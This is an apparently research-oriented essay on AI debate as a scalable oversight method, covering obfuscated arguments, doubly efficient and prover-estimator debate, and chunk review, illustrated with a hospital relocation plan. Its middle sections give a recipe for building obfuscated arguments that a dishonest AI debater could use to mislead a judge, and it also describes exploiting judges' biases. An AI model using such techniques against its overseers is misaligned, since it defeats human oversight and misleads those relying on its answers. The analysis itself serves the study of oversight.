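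Exactness matters in the halving game. Alice can defend the false $48 million total by spreading the extra million evenly, with half a million in each half of the list and so on down to about $977 per line. If the lines are exact, the judge sees the $977 discrepancy and Alice loses. If the lines are estimates, a reasonable judge would not call any of her figures a lie, because each is only about 2% too high.

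Claims about averages are by nature hard to refute with examples. In *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, Wayne notes that one slow request refutes a company's promise that "our maximum response time is under 10 milliseconds", but no single request refutes the same promise about the average. Clarkson and Schneider go further: no finite set of slow runs refutes it, because the system might have enough quick runs elsewhere to bring the average down. A finished plan has a fixed set of sections, so someone who read all of it could settle a claim about an average, but a handful of examples usually can't.

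Irving and colleagues acknowledge that questions about statistics force a debate to have a depth of at least log n, even for the mean of a large data set. The debaters have to split the data, state the mean of each part, and repeat until they reach a single item. They also need to name the parts in a way the judge understands, which is harder for a fair division of patients by how hard they are to move than for a range such as "lines 1 to 512".

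A stated figure does help with some statistics, such as the median. Short summaries of the chunks aren't enough to work out the median cost, but if the plan claims a median of $12,000, a checker only has to count the lines below, at and above $12,000 in each chunk. These counts can be added across chunks, so the halving game works for them too.

Many judgements can't be made by simply adding up the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that a debate explores a single line of evidence, whereas a conclusion may depend on many. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. This works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they say it is unclear whether it works in general.

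Zooming in on single passages might not expose an unsound strategy. Suppose the plan accepts twelve risks, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, and all of them fall in the same six weeks. The hospital can cope with two failures at once but not three. If the risks are independent, the chance of three or more failures is about 11%, which is too high for a hospital. Bob can't show the flaw by zooming in on any one risk, because a 10% chance is acceptable on its own. He has to show the judge the summary itself, and Alice can then dispute the dates, the individual chances, the limit of two failures or the assumption of independence. Passages in the plan can settle the dates. But the plan probably doesn't cover whether a heatwave would make several of the risks go wrong together, and a judge who doesn't understand how probabilities combine won't know why that matters.

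Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if a debater has overstated it. This seems sensible for an argument made of many small pieces of evidence, but they say it needs experiments because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

A forecast can hide a flaw in a similar way. The halving game works for a simulation without chance, because a simulation with a false outcome must contain a false step. With chance involved, a dishonest Alice can pick the random events so that every step is plausible but the outcome is very unlikely. Suppose the plan's day-by-day forecast has no late ambulance in 42 days, although each day has a 10% chance of one. Halving the forecast leads to a single day without a late ambulance, which is 90% likely, so the judge sides with Alice even though the chance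 of 42 such days in a row is about 1.2%.

Bob can still win here by counting, because there should be about four days with a late ambulance and the forecast has none. Irving and colleagues mention that the honest debater might reply by finding a measure that develops implausibly, but they don't believe that such a measure always exists. Another reply is to present an equally plausible forecast that leads to a different decision. This shows that forecasts can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic, though real agents probably couldn't learn to play that version. Irving and colleagues left the problem open in 2018. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has since brought chance into the theory by comparing the debaters' expected payoffs.

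### Claims that nothing is wrong

Sometimes the dispute is over whether something is missing from the plan. This is easier to settle when only one named thing is said to be missing. If Bob says the plan never arranges cover for the nurses, Alice can refute him by citing one passage that does. Chunk review also does well here, since the reviewer of each chunk can report whether it mentions such cover.

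The claim that no section contradicts another is harder to check, because it covers every pair of sections. As in set disjointness, a helper without an opponent has no short proof of such a claim in the worst case. In theory, no such proof is needed if there is an opponent who wins by naming a contradiction. If Bob always found and named any contradiction that existed, his silence would prove that there was none.

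In practice, Bob's silence is weaker evidence, as a critic's is, and how much weaker depends on the type of flaw. Suppose 10% of plans contain a clash between two sections and 10% contain a circle. Bob finds 95% of the clashes but only 20% of the circles. If he raises no objection, the chance of a clash falls from 10% to about 0.6%, while the chance of a circle falls only to about 8%. A single detection rate for all flaws would hide this difference. Anyone relying on his silence about circles has to test him on plans with planted circles.

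Bob's silence may also become less informative as training goes well. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to point out lies because there are none left, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this but isn't guaranteed to. Once the agents had forgotten, Bob would be silent because he no longer knew how to point out lies, and the transcripts would look the same as those of a strong opponent who had found no flaw. There are also flaws that a capable and willing opponent can't locate.

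The table shows what each method can do with each flaw if the agents play well and the judge makes no mistakes about the text in view. "Chunks" means the judge sees four consecutive sections at a time. "All pairs" means the judge sees every pair of sections, one pair at a time, and gives a yes/no verdict on each.

| Flaw or claim | Passages needed to show it | Chunks | All pairs | Critic | Debate |
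| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Error inside one section | 1 | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| (b) Clash between two sections | 2 | Only if the reports list both facts | Finds it | Quotes both sections | Quotes both sections |
| (c) Clash that is only apparent | 2 to suggest it, 1 more to clear it | No false alarm, because no chunk contains both sections | False alarm | Possible false alarm | Alice shows the third section |
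| (f) Trail of definitions | 4 | Only if the reports amount to a glossary | Misses it | Four look-ups | Four look-ups; on long trails, a dispute about one step |
| (e) Circle of sixteen | 16 | Only if the reports list every dependence | Misses it | Sixteen quotations | Four halvings and one section |
| (d) Wrong total | All 1,024 lines | Adds up the subtotals | Misses it | States the right total, which the judge can't easily confirm | Ten halvings and one line |
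| Wrong average of estimates | Nearly all the estimates | Adds up the subtotals, if each chunk's estimates are sound | Misses it | Same problem as with the total | Small errors can stay hidden |
| (g) Many small risks at once | All the risks and their dates | Only if the reports list risks by week | Misses it | Offers a summary | Works if the judge can tell how the risks combine |
| "No section contradicts another" | One clash refutes it; nothing short proves it | Can't establish it | Establishes it for pairs | The critic's silence | The opponent's silence |

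## Where both methods fail

In the halving games, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. Now suppose Alice argues that the emergency generators can power the hospital during the move. Her full argument would have 1,000 short steps, but she states ten main claims and offers to break down any that Bob disputes. Bob knows generators well enough to be almost certain that her conclusion is wrong. Exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false, but none of the ten main claims looks more doubtful than the others, and he doesn't have time to check every step.

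A single line is enough to show this flaw, but Bob can't quote it because he doesn't know which one it is. If he disputes one of the ten claims at random, then one of its ten parts, then one of that part's ten steps, he reaches the false step about once in 1,000 debates. Alice may not know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments *obfuscated* in 2020, after finding that dishonest debaters in their physics trials could often construct them.

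The judge can't tell who is right by listening to both sides. Alice says the chance of an error is too small to worry about, and Bob says it is too large, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Bob's knowledge of generators doesn't help if it comes from long experience that he can't turn into reasons the judge would follow.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe:

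1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is strong enough to support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this many times.

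At the end, the debater either has a true claim to defend or has collected many false ones that the argument assumes. The debater doesn't need to know which of them are false.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let F be a false claim and A a statement that is as likely to be true as not. The dishonest debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one assertion is false, and it is equally likely to be either.

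To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Under that convention, both assertions are true if A is true, and exactly one is false if A is false. The debater can defend "if A, then F" in the same way. Each round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds any of 1,024 assertions could be the false one.

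The best-known illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater says it has prime factors, and offers a test that identifies composite numbers along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none from X up to the square root of RSA-2048. One claim must be false, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. But an honest debater who could always say which one could find the factor by repeating this about 1,000 times, with a new X each time.

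Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The physics questions worried them more, and they believed they could build obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two that they published had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument worked out, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between nearly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

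This evidence comes from one team's trials on physics problems. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, according to a reply to a reader's question.

### Random checks and full checks

A judge who can't rely on Bob to find the error can check steps at random. If only one of 1,000 steps is false, checking 50 finds it 5% of the time. The chance of finding an error is much higher when a bad argument contains many false steps.

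| False steps among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 20 | about 64% | about 140 |
| 100 | over 99% | about 30 |

Fifty clean checks are therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound if one false step is enough to ruin it. A judge who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of one false step should still put it at 49% afterwards. If a bad argument would contain 20 false steps, the same checks lower the chance that the argument is bad from 50% to about 26%.

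Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would find a flaw when its conclusion is wrong. This requires an argument short enough for people to check most of it, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. They had hoped that debate with cross-examination could handle exponentially long arguments. With debaters who have realistic computing power, they expect it to handle only arguments that a debater could write out in full.

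Exhaustive chunk checking does better here than adversarial selection because nobody has to know where the flaw is. If each step takes 100 words to state, including what it assumes, the whole generator argument is 100,000 words long. A person could read that in about seven hours, and a model could read it for about 70 cents at $5 per million input tokens. A judge who checks every step without making mistakes will find the false one, whereas 50 debates in which Bob guesses have about a 5% chance of exposing it. Barnes and Christiano make the same point: with enough budget to check that many steps, the debaters could write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check them.

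Both methods need a judge who can assess each step alone, so neither can catch flaws like the circle of departments (e). The judge must also be accurate. One who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps raises about ten false alarms in the generator argument, and a defender who can explain those steps becomes useful again.

Both methods fail when an argument is too long to check in full and its only flaw is one step that nobody can locate. A full check eventually becomes too expensive as arguments get longer. A model could read an argument of a million steps for about $670, while a person would need about 7,000 hours. For RSA-2048, the range up to the square root contains about 2^1024 numbers, which is too many to check on any budget.

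### Writing out the whole argument

The first reply to this problem, *doubly efficient debate*, avoids it by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* introduced the method in 2023, and a 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains the simplest version. It otherwise works like the one-exchange check of the budget total.

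The name means that the method is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The 2023 paper also proves this for judges whose answers vary at random. Alice then predicts how likely the judge is to say yes at each step, and Bob can challenge a prediction.

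In effect, Bob checks every chunk, and the judge reads only the step he reports. Bob can do this because he can predict what the judge would say about each step. This is the same remedy as a full check, except that Bob, whose time is less scarce than the judge's, does most of the reading. The method also depends on Bob finding and reporting flaws, since people would trust Alice's answer whenever he raised no objection.

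Somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An AI system may reach an answer in 1,000 steps that make sense only to another AI system. If explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that a person can judge, the full argument has a million steps. The researchers consider an extreme case, in which a model has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and explaining the rule in human terms would take about as many steps as the data has entries.

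Using two levels saves work but brings back obfuscation. Alice writes the 1,000 AI-sized steps, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one into 1,000 human-sized steps, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can assert things at the first level that neither agent knows to be true. For example, she could divide the possible factors of a number into 1,000 intervals and claim that each is empty. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he would have to search every interval to find out which.

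The 2024 post suggests letting Bob test Alice. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the intervals for that number. Bob already knows the answer, so if the copy claims that every interval is empty, he can prove that it is bluffing. This works only if he can make questions that look like the real ones and come with known answers. The post gives a counterexample, a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards), where producing a solved puzzle is as hard as solving one. A commenter pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were equally hard, and the researchers had no useful way to formalise that.

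### Betting on the subclaims

In the other main reply, Bob no longer has to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

1. Alice states her conclusion, and Bob says how likely it is to be true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
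4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until it is small enough for the judge to check.

Alice gains points if Bob's next estimates or the judge's final verdict show that he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction. The points at stake grow each round.

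In the generator argument, Bob starts at 0% because he is sure that the conclusion is false. He knows that one of the ten main claims must be wrong but has no idea which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates then develop like this:

| Claim under discussion | Steps it covers | Bob's probability that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conclusion | 1,000 | 0% |
| One main claim | 100 | 90% |
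| One part of it | 10 | 99% |
| One step | 1 | 99.9% |

Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't gain by challenging these probabilities. Suppose she picks a main claim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and Bob was off by 10 points. The tenth time it is false and he was off by 90 points in the other direction, so her average gain is zero. To win, she has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the older game Bob had to find the error himself.

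When Alice's argument is sound, a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates that an honest Bob would give for a flawed one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but by the time the judge checks a single step, his estimate that it is true is 99.9%. The step is true, so he is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, which is the symmetry that Barnes and Christiano described. The protocol therefore has to treat both cases the same way, and it rejects Alice in both.

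Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong. In their example of a more stable claim, two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the claim is that most do. Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

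Getting a useful training signal from an argument with d levels takes about ρ^d debates, where ρ depends on stability. With three levels, that is 1,000 debates if ρ = 10, which is no better than picking steps at random, and 64 if ρ = 4. This makes the "robust enough" half of Barnes and Christiano's conclusion more exact.

The main theorem shows that, under these assumptions, an honest Alice who can answer all of her own subclaims and has a stable argument earns a positive payoff on average, whatever Bob does. It also shows that, against a dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her gains close to zero with effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. An unstable argument can therefore make the protocol reject a correct answer, but it doesn't make the protocol reward a wrong one.

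"Comparable effort" needs some qualification. The bound on Bob's effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 64 when Alice splits each claim in two and over a billion when she splits it in ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find him.

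The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions. The payoffs reward Alice for being right in general, but the judge can't always tell who is right in a particular debate. That may be enough for training a model, but it is much less useful to someone who has to accept or reject a single hospital plan.

### How much the stability assumption excludes

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had always seen the difficulty as accepting good arguments, since it was already possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. She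 also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why the result shouldn't count as a substantial update. Perhaps many people who knew about the problem had not realised that it threatens only the acceptance of good arguments, and the result would be news to them. Both positions are reasonable, since they differ mainly over what people believed beforehand. For the generator argument, which needs all of its 1,000 steps, Barnes's point is decisive.

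Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that relevant questions fall into two classes. In the first, which includes mathematics, the answer depends on every step, and debaters could support it with proofs that a computer verifies. In the second, the answer rests on a lot of uncertain evidence, which would suit their protocol. The generator calculation doesn't fit well into either class, because every step must be right and some steps are engineering judgements.

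The July 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges that the definition of stability caused an error in an earlier version's main theorem, and replaces that definition.

Alice's argument can also seem stable when it isn't. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a majority vote over them is reliable. Suppose eleven pieces of evidence are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If all eleven rely on the same estimate of the generators' load, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases. Each piece looks equally reliable either way, so checking them one at a time can't reveal the difference. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note about the paper's earlier version,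 works out the general case. If the errors have a correlation of even 0.01, any amount of evidence is worth no more than 100 independent pieces.

The only training experiment so far was discouraging but provides little evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as prover and estimator on QuALITY, the reading test from the story experiments. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear improvement, and the prover hardly changed. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% although it had the whole passage.

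Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and say it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment can't really support that conclusion. The smallest model's prover was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a run of 100, and they list model size and computing power among the limitations. They also used shallow debates without planted errors. The result does show that training may not reach an equilibrium that is good in theory.

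In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able agents, one of them truthful, and they propose a method with no opponent. A single agent carries out a long computation that relies on many human judgements, and the judge checks a few of them. This works if the computation is *robust*, which means that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. The number of checks is then on the order of 1/ε, which is 50 for an ε of 2%. The agent must commit to all its answers at the start so that it can't adapt them to the checks.

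Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers isn't worth much. They cite a proof that when a result does depend on every answer, no single-agent method of this kind works for all computations, because the judge would have to check everything. An opponent may therefore be unnecessary for robust arguments. But the steps that combine the judgements have to be a precise computation, which the case for a hospital plan usually isn't.

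The problem of obfuscated arguments remains open. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, credits prover-estimator debate with avoiding obfuscation only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements for a safety case based on debate. In the discussion with Barnes, Irving said that most later experiments on scalable oversight had been too small to detect the problem, so the fact that they didn't report it isn't reassuring.

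### Qualities with no decisive passage

An obfuscated argument has a false step somewhere, but other flaws can't be located in any one passage. A novel can drag even though each chapter is well written, and a codebase can have tidy modules but be divided in a way that makes every future change difficult. The hospital plan's unsound strategy (g) is another example. Someone could list the dates of its clustered risks, but a list may not be enough to decide whether the hospital should move in stages or all at once.

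Chunk scores lose such qualities because they don't reflect arrangement. If a reviewer scores each chapter alone and the rule takes the average, the novel gets the same score with its chapters in any order, even though its pace depends on that order. A good summary of each chapter might mention how tense it is. But a quiet chapter can be a relief after a battle and dull after three other quiet chapters, and the reviewer of that chapter doesn't know what came before.

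Quotations chosen by debaters have the opposite weakness. Suppose two novels have 300 scenes each, and 30 scenes drag in one and 90 in the other. Bob needs only four dragging scenes to make his case, and Alice needs only four lively ones to answer him. Both can easily find them in either novel, so the judge could see equally convincing quotations from each.

A judge shown forty randomly drawn scenes would tell these two books apart about 95% of the time, so random evidence would be enough, as in the image experiments. This assumes that the judge can recognise a dragging scene without its surroundings, which is often in doubt.

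Barnes and Christiano attribute debate's trouble here to the difference between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from many examples. An editor who has read thousands of manuscripts may be right that the middle of a novel sags without being able to prove it to someone who has read ten novels. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of something, but they can far less often write down an argument for it in which a layperson could verify every step, which is what debate requires of the agents.

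There is still a good case for debate. An agent that has read the whole artifact can turn a vague complaint into a testable prediction. Bob could claim that adding a second currency to a payment system would require changes in 40 files, and the judge could have a programmer try it. He could also claim that the hospital has no fallback if the first week slips by three days, and Alice would have to show one. A fixed partition has no agent to propose such tests, which require knowledge of the whole artifact. In a debate, the opponent can also object if a test is unfair or if the 40 files need only one changed word each.

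Debate rules can also let debaters argue about the overall impression. In their physics trials, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a set of true claims with a misleading implication, leaving the honest debater no false claim to attack. They added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. The honest debater could then dispute the implication. In case (g), Bob could accept every statement about the individual risks and argue only about what they imply together.

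The stability condition may favour debate here. A verdict on pace doesn't depend on any one scene, so a mistake about a few of them shouldn't change it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law, to be stable, and holistic judgements look like that kind of argument. If so, these questions would suit prover-estimator debate for the same reason that no single quotation can settle them.

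Prover-estimator debate ends with a small claim that the judge assesses directly, such as whether scene 112 drags. If the answer depends on the previous twenty scenes, the judge is no better off than a reviewer who sees only one chapter. The debaters could summarize those scenes, but deciding whether the summary is fair would require another judgement about the whole. The scenes are also not independent evidence, since one author wrote them all and the judge brings the same taste to each.

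Pfau raised a similar doubt about research. Much of what people would want from an AI researcher is advice such as "run this experiment next", which rests partly on taste. He suggested studying this problem with a question such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what is natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case. But the right answer is in the textbook, so the experiment could at least measure whether judges learn anything from such arguments.

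Debate seems likely to help with a holistic quality to the extent that the agents can translate it into consequences somebody can check. Architecture is probably the easiest of the three, because programmers can try changes. Strategy is harder, since a hospital moves only once, though records of other hospitals' moves would be some evidence. For pace, it may be better to give the whole novel to a few readers and note where they put it down. No experiment has compared chunk scores with debate on any of these qualities.

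Taste also introduces errors that more evidence doesn't cancel out. In the comments on the prover-estimator post, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people reliably rate pleasant-sounding claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she could steer every debate to exploit that bias. Irving answered that such a bias could cause harm even if people judged every branch of the argument without shortcuts. Similarly, a judge who reads every chunk of a novel and mistakes quiet scenes for slow ones will make that mistake throughout.
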